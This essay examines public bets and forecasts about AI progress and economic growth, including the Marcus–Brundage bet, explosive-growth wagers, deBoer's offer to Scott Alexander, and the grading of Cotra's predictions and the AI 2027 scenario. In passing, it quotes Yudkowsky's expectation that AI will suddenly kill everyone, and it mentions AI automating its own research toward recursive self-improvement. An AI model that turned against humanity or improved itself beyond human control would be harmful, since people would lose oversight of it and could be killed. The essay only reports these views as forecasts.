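In early January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, he should have expected to lose about $16,300. Metaculus forecasters also gave AI a 99% chance of passing the novel-reading test before 2030 and a 90% chance of handling the proofs, so they doubted the full combination and the early deadline much more than those individual abilities. The 17% now looks too low, though Brundage's chance still looks lower than the 91% he needed to break even.

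Brundage did not have to be as confident as the stakes suggest. Both men promised to donate their money whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. Suppose Brundage would have donated $20,000 anyway, counts Marcus's $2,000 as extra money for charity, and thinks that a dollar given to one of Marcus's choices does half as much good as a dollar given to one of his own. His break-even probability is then 82%. Going by the stakes, Marcus needed only a 9% chance of winning to break even, and the announcement warned readers not to infer his beliefs from the stakes.

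Marcus separately forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this correct and said that AI had perhaps met the novel-reading test by then.

### Olympiad gold and research mathematics

In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky compared forecasts while arguing about whether AI would progress gradually or in sudden jumps. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected jumps, gave at least 16%, but they didn't bet money on it.

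AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky's forecast did slightly better than Christiano's. If Yudkowsky meant exactly 16%, against Christiano's 8%, an observer who initially thought the two forecasts equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's with about two-thirds confidence. Christiano's figure was close to the one AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament.

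Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads. *hurtling through 2026* notes that every model failed the sixth and hardest problem in 2025. Gemini's 35 points equal full marks on the other five, so it could win gold without the ability that Christiano considered least likely.

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own that he judged as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Litt conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced several new results by its model Astra. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* quotes him as saying that AI had not yet written such papers but would very soon. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a central problem in number theory, came three months later, but it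 might not meet the bet's terms because it had a human co-author.

Litt had assumed that AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. Instead, he found that AI's best work covered a fairly small part of what mathematicians do. He thinks the models still lack many human skills but make up for this with superhuman abilities elsewhere, such as their enormous knowledge of existing mathematics. Christiano's point about trade-offs between steps applies here too, because AI succeeded without some human skills that Litt had treated as necessary.

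### Progress on tests and change in the economy

After Barnett conceded, one reader argued that he should accept the original post's short timelines. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. Over about two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. He thought the 2030s were the most likely decade for that transformation, but allowed for long delays from regulation or war.

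The evidence from AI's progress did affect his long-range forecast, which changed by a substantial 23 years. But the seven milestones could provide much stronger evidence against short timelines than for them. Suppose someone in 2022 gave short timelines a 30% chance, and thought AI had a 95% chance of meeting at least two milestones by 2026 if timelines were short and a 40% chance if they were long. The table shows how they should update, and how this changes if they realise the milestones are easy and raise the 40% to 80%.

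| Chance of two milestones if timelines are long | Short timelines after success | Short timelines after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 34% | 10% |

Barnett had already made the bet when he discovered that its milestones were easy, so meeting them was weaker evidence about transformative AI than he had probably intended.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote arguing that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. AI Forecast Ledger's small collection of prominent predictions fits this so far. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and join the workforce as agents that year. However, AI now writes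 most of the code at leading AI companies, so some of the failed predictions may only have been early.

### A few bets with the same cause

Sceptics conceded three of the five bets years before their deadlines, and Caplan expects to lose a fourth. These results are weaker evidence that sceptics underestimate AI than five independent bets would be, because all five depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, and Barnett or Besiroglu took part in four. Early results also favour believers, as with the expert panel's forecasts, because believers can win before the deadline.

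Some believers have been wrong too. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Victor Taelin's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems with a computer proof assistant as well as he could, and the review judged his prediction false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That prediction was about nine months too early. A sceptic who had bet against either prediction would have won.

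The bettors also chose questions that suited them. Barnett and Besiroglu picked mostly benchmarks because they wanted tests that people with different views of AI would accept. Researchers already use benchmarks to measure progress, so developers have the data and the motivation to improve their scores. Marcus and Brundage took their tasks from lists that Marcus had published earlier, but left out physical ones such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Their bet therefore excluded the kind of task on which Barnett and Besiroglu's scepticism had proved most accurate.

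## Bets on economic growth and jobs

Bets on economic growth test the last stage of a transformative AI forecast, in which capable AI changes the economy. High costs, regulation or slow adoption could prevent fast growth even if the AI works well. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes three scenarios for 2030 published by Anthropic's economists. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but companies don't use it for everything it can do, and American GDP is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work, businesses adopt it very quickly, and growth reaches 15% a year.

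Fast growth would be strong evidence that the earlier stages had succeeded, but slow growth is weak evidence that any particular stage has failed. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most work by a bet's deadline, and a 25% chance that fast growth will follow if it can. They think fast growth is 15% likely overall. If it doesn't happen, that alone should lower their estimate for AI's ability only from 60% to 53%.

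### Terms and break-even probabilities

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. In 2023, Barnett made two bets that use this threshold, one with Sanders and one with Caplan. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of both. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho made the largest bet in August 2026, against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

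| Believers and sceptics | What has to happen | Sceptics' stake against believers' | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Sanders | World output or energy use passes 130% of its previous yearly peak by 1 January 2043 | $4,000 against $1,000, in an index fund | 20% |
| Barnett and Caplan | World output does so by the same date | $2,000 against $500, in an index fund | 20% |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044 | $5,000 against $1,000 | 17% |
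| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen; Moll and Ho | US output per person rises 15% within a year by the end of 2033 | $240,000 against $60,000 | 20% |

Three of the bets require a year of very fast growth, while Karnofsky's requires a very large total change over 20 years. Barnett would lose both of his bets even if world output grew by 25% a year for a decade, which would make it nine times as large. Karnofsky needs average growth of only 7.2% a year, though he believes his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period. He would also win if a catastrophe halved world output, because he expects AI to have a dramatic effect but isn't sure whether it will be good or bad.

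Even Anthropic's extreme scenario might not be enough for MacAskill's side to win. If total output grew by 15% and the population by 0.5%, output per person would grow by only 14.4%.

Other forecasters disagree about whether 20% is a sensible probability for explosive growth. In September 2025, the 43 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Caplan an 85% chance of beating Barnett, which implies a 15% chance of explosive growth. Two months earlier, the probability on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* was 45%, though that market had only about 30 traders. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Tabarrok sided with Moll but thought the August bet reflected a genuine disagreement.

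### The problems that the clauses solve

An economy can grow very fast by recovering from a recession. If output per person falls from 100 to 88 and then rises to 102, it has grown by 16% from its lowest point, but people are hardly richer than before the recession. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the agreement for the August 2026 bet, therefore compares each quarter with the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. The recovery in the example counts as 2% growth by this measure. Barnett's bets use the previous yearly peak, which has the same effect.

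Output per person also depends on who counts as a person. If output rose by 40% but statisticians added 100 million AI systems to a population of 350 million humans, official output per person would rise by only 9%. The August agreement rules this out by counting only humans.

Karnofsky was more worried about production that the statistics leave out. His example was AI systems that build huge amounts of equipment in outer space without selling any of it to people. Caplan has agreed to count such output even if it is missing from the official figures. The result therefore depends less on accounting rules and more on Caplan, who judges the bet.

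The problem could affect more than factories in space. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP is a good guide to which countries are richer and whether a country has grown richer over time, but a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures would be more prosperous. If he is right, AI could transform people's lives without producing the growth that most of these bets require.

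Inflation affects the value of the payment as well as the measurement of growth. If prices rise by 3% a year, $40,000 paid in early 2034 will buy about as much as $32,000 did in August 2026. The August bet and Karnofsky's bet both adjust the stakes for consumer prices.

Barnett's bets instead pay the later value of an investment made in July 2023 in an index fund of large American companies. Caplan's reason was that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. Using the fund can make the odds in dollars very different from 4:1. Suppose the fund rises tenfold with explosive growth and threefold without it. Barnett would then win $40,000 from Sanders or lose $3,000 to him, so he would break even if the probability of explosive growth were about 7%. That figure would be misleadingly low if a dollar were worth much less after explosive growth.

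Under the August agreement, if the government's figures put growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for its third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. The total is split into three separate bets, each between two people, so nobody is responsible for a partner's debt. Ho put up $200,000 of the sceptics' $240,000, so the total mostly reflects his confidence and wealth. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks.

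### Sanders's bet and his 0.4% forecast

Sanders's bet has the same deadline as the forecast of transformative AGI that he wrote with Allyn-Feuer. World output could hardly grow by 30% in a year without most of the conditions in that forecast, such as cheap AI labour, enough chips and electricity, and no major war or regulation to delay progress. The bet's clause about energy use most closely matches the forecast's step on chip and power production.

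Growth also requires time for businesses to put the technology to use, which the ten steps don't include. An AGI that met the contest's definition in December 2042 would prove the 0.4% forecast wrong but come too late to help Barnett. But Barnett could win without AGI as the contest defined it. AI that did most office work and some manual work might be enough, and so might a vast programme of building data centres that used a lot of energy without making the economy much larger.

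The bet therefore isn't a direct test of the 0.4%, and its odds provide very little evidence about it. If Sanders gave the event a 0.4% chance, his expected profit would be 0.996 × $1,000 − 0.004 × $4,000 = $980, measured in 2023 investments, which is almost all of Barnett's stake. He should then be willing to offer odds of up to 249:1, or $249,000 against $1,000. But someone who thought the event was 15% likely would also accept 4:1 and expect to make $250. To show that he believed the probability was close to 0.4%, Sanders would have to offer much longer odds, but few people would want to risk a sum as large as $249,000 to win $1,000 in 20 years.

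### deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

On 14 February 2026, deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be basically "normal" three years later. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and takes rapid AI progress seriously. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complained that people kept predicting extraordinary changes but couldn't show him any that had already happened. He chose economic statistics because they can be measured more objectively than AGI.

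Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces his 17 conditions, all of which must be true on 14 February 2029. Among them are:

- unemployment is no higher than 18%;
- GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, after inflation;
- labour productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years;
- no official occupational category has lost half its jobs;
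- the richest 1% receive less than 35% of income.

Alexander turned down the 2029 deadline. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes him as saying he was "game" for the same bet with a 2036 deadline, because he thought AGI would probably arrive in the early 2030s and take a few years to have such large effects. The two don't appear to have agreed on a date.

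His later forecasts fit this answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", the time between that point and AI actually doing half of those jobs, with a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. If the two are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 and a gap under three years is about 6%, and even then the change might come after deBoer's deadline. Alexander could therefore expect AGI fairly soon and still have good reason to refuse.

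Play-money traders on Manifold priced deBoer's conditions separately and together. In April 2026, prices for single conditions in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* ranged from 71%, for the occupational categories, to 92%, for two others. Multiplying all 17 prices gives about 8%. But traders put the chance of all 17 conditions holding at 60% on 18 February and 61% five days later.

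These prices come from different dates, so they aren't directly comparable. But Manifold's prices for the two least likely conditions, 78% and 71%, were the same on 8 March as in April. A joint price of 60% is also consistent with the separate prices. The probability that all 17 conditions hold can't exceed that of the least likely one, which is 71%.

The conditions are strongly linked because the same upheaval would break many of them. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an upheaval, in which each condition has a 60% chance of holding, and that otherwise each has a 99% chance. Each condition is then about 87% likely on its own, close to most of Manifold's prices. The chance that all 17 hold is:

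0.7 × 0.99¹⁷ + 0.3 × 0.6¹⁷ ≈ 59%

Multiplying the separate 87% figures would give only about 10%. Some of deBoer's conditions also nearly follow from others. For example, if productivity grows by less than 20%, GDP can hardly grow by 35% unless people work about an eighth more hours.

The separate prices are probably too low as well. A price of 89% for the unemployment condition implies an 11% chance of unemployment above 18% by early 2029, which seems very high. But traders have little incentive to correct the price, because they would have to tie up money until 2029.

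The condition on occupations is the weakest, partly because its wording is unclear. It could apply to about 20 broad groups, such as healthcare support, or to roughly 800 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. If each had an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of losing half its jobs, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 1% with the broad groups and 33% with the detailed ones. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, called the condition rash because deBoer could lose the bet if one tiny occupation shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Ignoring that condition, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning but expected many or all of deBoer's limits to be breached within six to eight years.

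Many readers complained instead that the limits were absurdly generous. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer replied that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and that it was hard to choose limits that wouldn't make him lose because of some other disaster. This is a good reason for wide limits, but they make a win for him less informative. He could win even if unemployment reached 17% or productivity grew by 6% a year, about twice the rate the Economic Innovation Group gives for the boom of 1995–2004.

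### Bets on unemployment and productivity

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. deBoer would not lose on the unemployment condition at most of the rates in that range. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment.

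*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a bet from May 2025 with a lower threshold. Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if American unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Manheim therefore breaks even if the probability of unemployment that high is one-third.

Manheim could win for reasons that have little to do with AI. He expected AI to arrive fairly soon, but he was also pessimistic about American economic policy and thought a recession was increasingly likely. An AI stock market crash could help him win by causing unemployment. He described the bet as close to fair by his own estimates, and said he made it mainly to put his views on record. One reader objected that bets are more informative when both people think they have a large advantage. If people accept terms they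 consider roughly fair just to have a bet, observers learn less about how much they disagree.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on a much smaller change. According to The Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity outside farming grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029, compared with 1.1% in the 2010s. He expected a slow start because companies first have to spend time and money reorganising around a new technology. In early 2026 he thought the benefits were starting to appear.

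At 1.8% a year, productivity rises by about 20% in ten years, which is as much as deBoer's conditions allow in three years. Brynjolfsson could therefore win even if AI is far from transformative. His colleague Daniel Rock, who expects him to win, thinks any AI effect in the figures so far probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is still too new.

### The argument over bottlenecks

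Barnett argues that AI could remove one of the main limits on growth, the number of workers. Factories can make chips much faster than parents can raise children, and developers can copy software very cheaply. The growing AI workforce would also do research that improves AI. He expects this process to increase growth drastically unless people agree to slow it down. He thinks growth may already be extremely fast by the time physical limits stop it from accelerating.

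Caplan answers that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks in resources, distribution, technology and politics. He thinks the political ones are the hardest to overcome, since regulation has held back nuclear power for generations and builders can wait a decade for permits. A superintelligent AI might try to persuade regulators, but he thinks there is a limit to how persuasive anything can be.

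Part of his argument seems to rest on a misreading of his own bet. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year", but reaching 130% of the previous peak requires only a 30% rise.

Still, bottlenecks can slow growth a lot even if they affect only part of the economy. If 40% of output comes from activities that AI can't speed up, the other 60% has to grow by 25% in a year for the total to grow by 15%, and by 50% for the total to grow by 30%. If a power station takes four years to get permits and six to build, it would still take four years even if AI made construction instant.

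One of Caplan's readers suggested that other countries could outcompete those with strict rules. This could happen, but not immediately. If a country with 10% of world output allowed everything and the rest of the world did not grow, its economy would have to quadruple in a year to raise world output by 30%. If it doubled every year instead, world growth would pass 30% in the third year. War can also overcome political obstacles. American output grew by about 19% in 1942, although the country still had spare workers and factories after the Depression and the government was directing much of production.

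Economists also disagree about growth when they assume the technology works. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe forecasts ranging from Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years to claims that world output could grow by over 30% a year. In their own model, growth surges more easily than they had expected. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one participant gave explosive growth a 65% chance if AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

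These are conditional probabilities for the last stage of the forecast, and they largely determine who should bet. With a break-even probability of 20%, someone who gives the last stage 65% should accept the bet if they think automation in time is more than about 31% likely. Clancy, who gives the last stage less than 20%, should refuse even if automation in time is certain.

Most forecasters in a recent survey were closer to Clancy's view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave an average 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI can do the work of highly competent chief executives and robots outperform people in homes and factories. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year to 2050. AI experts' median for 2050 was higher, but still only 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI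 Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

In a passage quoted by the blog Bayesian Investor, the study attributes 0.3% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030 to disagreement about AI's capabilities and 16.1% to disagreement about what would happen at a given level of capability. Debates about benchmarks would therefore do little to narrow the gap between these forecasts. The medians are poor evidence about the exact chance of a year of 15% growth, because someone who expects 3.5% growth might still give explosive growth a 5% or 10% chance.

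### Do believers offer timid bets?

Sceptics often complain that people who predict an intelligence explosion become cautious when asked to bet on it. In one online argument, a writer had given about a 60% chance to growth like that described in the scenario *AI 2027*. When a critic pressed him for a bet, he offered one that American GDP would grow by at least 10% in at least one of the next 15 years. The critic thought the writer must be extremely risk-averse, not believe what he had written, or have left out important qualifications. The writer answered that he was not confident about the next few years, and put the chance of 10% growth by 2029 below 50%.

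His answer is consistent if the 60% had no early deadline, but readers couldn't have known that from the original claim. The modest threshold is weaker evidence of insincerity than the critic suggested, because anyone proposing a bet wants terms that favour their side, and a 10% year is easier to reach than a 30% year. The critic could have learned more by offering a harder target at longer odds. If the writer thought a 30% year within 15 years had a 40% chance, he should refuse even odds but accept 2:1.

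Grilo had a similar exchange with Thomas Kwa, who thought there was more than a 25% chance that world energy use would rise by 25% in a single year before 2035. Grilo offered to risk $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, a bet that would break even at a probability of 25%. Kwa thought he would gain on average but declined. He didn't consider himself the best person to bet on short timelines, and suspected that financial markets offered better odds on such an unlikely event.

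Cowen has challenged people worried about AI to name investments that fit their views. Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the worried people he knows mostly recommend betting on AI's success, by buying Nvidia shares or options that pay out if the stock market rises sharply. Someone with such investments may not need a private bet with a sceptic, who might not pay.

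Some people who expect AI to be extremely dangerous don't expect fast economic growth first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's main expectation, that the economy will grow by about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Christiano gave more than a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Years of ordinary growth would count against Christiano's forecast but fit Yudkowsky's, so Yudkowsky has no reason to bet on fast growth.

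## How much a record of past forecasts supports a long-range one

The bets on explosive growth may take until 2033 or even 2043 to settle. People often judge long-range forecasters sooner, by the accuracy of their earlier predictions. For example, when the scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* argued that it should be taken seriously partly because the scenario's lead author had got a lot right in a 2021 forecast. This argument is reasonable, but showing that someone forecasts well takes more results than most people expect, and those results may be weak evidence of how well that person can forecast events decades away.

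### How many results it takes

Suppose one forecaster gives 20% to events that happen 20% of the time, and another gives 20% to events that happen 40% of the time. An observer who wants to tell them apart usually accepts a 5% risk of wrongly doubting the good forecaster (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of catching the bad one (the power). If p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ is the true frequency, the number of independent results needed is roughly:

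n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For rates of 20% and 40%, the number of forecasts needed is (0.784 + 0.412)² / 0.2², or about 36. The observer would doubt a forecaster who gave each of 36 events a 20% chance if 12 or more of them happened. That would occur about 4% of the time if the forecaster were calibrated, and about 84% of the time if the true chance of each event were 40%.

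Smaller errors take many more results to detect. If events given a 20% chance really happen 30% of the time, the observer needs about 137 results. If they happen 25% of the time, the observer needs about 530. Forecasts of 80% count too, because an 80% chance that something will happen is a 20% chance that it won't. Even so, someone who publishes ten forecasts of either kind a year would need almost four years to reach 36.

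A single long-range forecast provides far less evidence, especially if the event doesn't happen. Suppose one person gives transformative AI by 2043 a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the result favours the first person by 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24 to 1. An observer who was evenly split between them would move only to 55% in favour of the first. If it does arrive, the result favours the second person by 20 to 1, and the observer would move to 95% in favour of the second. At these probabilities, it would take about 14 independent events not happening to provide as much evidence as one happening.

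### Ten questions with one cause

These calculations assume that the results are independent, but most AI questions depend heavily on the overall pace of progress. Suppose a forecaster gives ten milestones a 20% chance each of happening this year. There is a 25% chance that progress is fast, which would make each milestone 65% likely. Otherwise, each is 5% likely. Each 20% forecast is correct, because 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 5% = 20%. But in a fast year about six or seven of the milestones will probably happen, and the forecaster will look far too cautious. In a slow year probably none or one will happen, and the forecaster will look slightly too bold.

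If ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes, n questions are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example ρ is 0.42, so the ten questions provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Adding more doesn't help much, because the equivalent number of independent questions can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.4. Even if the correlation were 0.1, the limit would be ten, well short of 36. Forecasters can exceed this limit only by adding questions that depend on something else, or by repeating the exercise over many years.

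An estimate METR published in autumn 2026 shows how strong the common cause can be. It put AI progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier rate. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Anyone who had assumed steady progress when forecasting coding speed, benchmark scores and mathematics would probably have been too low on all three, because the same acceleration affected them all.

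### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published ten predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In August she scored the predictions herself, with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. The table gives her verdicts from Planned Obsolescence (2026).

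| Task | January forecast | Position on 13 August |
|---|---|---|
| Play *Pokémon* or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a fairly coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | 80% | Not yet, but on track |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
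| Match a top player at the new game *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not yet |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Nowhere near |
| Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet, but possible this year |
| Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or an equally good visual novel | 20% | No |
| Write a paper good enough for a top theoretical computer science or maths venue | 20% | Done "in spirit" |

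If Cotra was calibrated, AI should complete about four of the first five tasks and one of the second five by 31 December. By August it had already completed about that many, apart from one of the easier tasks. She concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, and was furthest ahead in mathematics.

A good final score won't prove much. A calibrated forecaster would expect eight of these ten predictions to fall on the right side of 50%, but someone who is right only 60% of the time would still get at least eight about 17% of the time. The score can also fail to reveal a mistake about pace, because the tasks range from easy to hard. If progress is faster than she expected, more of the 80% forecasts will be right but more of the 20% forecasts will be wrong, so the number of correct predictions may barely change. The total number of tasks completed, which she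 expected to be about five, is a better test of her forecast of the pace.

Some verdicts depend on how the grader reads the wording. Fable's answer was that somebody had probably already used AI to organise a birthday party without announcing it. Sol's answer was no, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's. She counted the maths paper because AI had proved enough new theorems, but several people told her that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. In January her standard for *Slay the Spire 2* was a top player's win rate. In August it was the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is presumably easier to match. The change didn't affect the verdict, because AI hadn't met either standard, but another grader might have noticed it sooner.

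Early judgments of her numerical forecasts were not reliable either. Her median forecast for METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by early March she thought this was clearly too low. In November, METR estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks, only slightly above her forecast.

Her forecasts for 2025, however, were too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on AI companies' revenue. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, and the actual figure was $30.5 billion, according to Sage, the organisation that ran the survey and decided the results. She suspects that part of the error came from the survey, which gave the 2024 figure as $4.5 billion. A friend estimated it at $6.4 billion, and applying her growth rate to that figure would have produced a forecast of about $24 billion.

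### AI 2027 and its authors' dates

*AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland said the authors had aimed for the most plausible story at that level of detail, and had based its dates roughly on Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, that median had moved a year later, and most of Kokotajlo's co-authors expected events later still. Astral Codex Ten suggested treating the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that the authors gave faster progress only about a 20% chance. Most of them therefore expected reality to fall somewhat behind the scenario.

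In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, AI 2027. For each quantity, it compared the actual rate of change with the rate in the scenario. If a benchmark score took 12 months to rise as far as the scenario expected in eight, for instance, its pace would be 67% of the scenario's. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%.

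That figure depends on how the authors combined the results. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than measures of ability. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also reports a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when all 15 count equally. Averages can also hide opposite results. The 80% score for finance combined revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with company valuations, which had been behind, as one of the authors explained in a reply to critics on Second Thoughts.

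The authors also graded the scenario's narrative. They thought it had correctly described early AI agents as impressive but unreliable, but had been wrong to give the leading company a lead of three to nine months. The real lead was two months at most. By August 2026 they had found a bigger error. The scenario had predicted that China would merge its AI projects by the middle of that year, and this did not appear to have happened.

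*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August grading, put the pace at 70–90%. But it dropped the old benchmark and computing predictions, and one about a Chinese company for which there was too little data, so the rise from 65% doesn't simply measure faster progress.

Their dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The table shows how Kokotajlo's changed. The rows cover different events, so small differences between their dates don't mean much.

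| When he gave it | Event | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | AI begins to improve itself very rapidly | 2027 |
| April 2025 | The same | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | AI automates coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI makes even the best human AI researchers unnecessary | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The last change followed METR's estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later. They all now thought AI would probably make human AI researchers unnecessary during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Lifland had previously expected this in about 2030.

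Someone who added years to the forecast because of the 65% grade would have revised it in the opposite direction from the authors. That person could still be right, because the authors' revision is itself only a forecast and 2027 hasn't happened yet. But the difference shows how much the choice of measure matters. One of the scenario's worst scores in August was for how much AI speeds up research, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the 2025 speedup. Three months later, reality was ahead of the scenario on a closely related measure.

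Other evidence still puts progress behind *AI 2027*'s forecast. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI on real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. METR's estimate was about Anthropic and the overall pace of progress, so both findings could be right. Naam's finding is probably more relevant to how soon AI will change ordinary work.

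The November change also counts against the authors' earlier forecasts. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given acceleration like this about a 4% chance. If another forecaster had given it 20%, the result would favour that forecaster over Kokotajlo by 5 to 1.

### Which predictions people get to see

*2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor's yearly review on the forum LessWrong, seems to support the opposite conclusion, that forecasters expect too much. It covers 12 predictions about 2025, of which Taylor judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, while the tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated language models. One person had predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, but the best score was about 37%.

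Taylor calls the list a convenience sample and notes that it is probably biased, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect AI to be impressive. The verdicts also don't show how close the misses were. One prediction, about an open model that could match OpenAI's o3, failed because the model arrived a few months late. Only one of the 12 predictions included a numerical probability, so the list can't be used to measure calibration.

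Selection can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are. If 200 people each make five predictions that are no better than coin flips, about six of them will get all five right. Those six will probably publicize their records, and few people will hear about the other 194. A reader who sees only the six perfect records can't tell whether they came from luck or skill.

The best protection against selective reporting is to fix the questions and collect everyone's answers before the results are known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses a survey of this kind. People still choose whether to take part, but they can't leave out their worst answers later. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, offers some of the same protection by publishing about ten predictions each year and grading all of them in the next edition. It counts 33 of the 69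 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.
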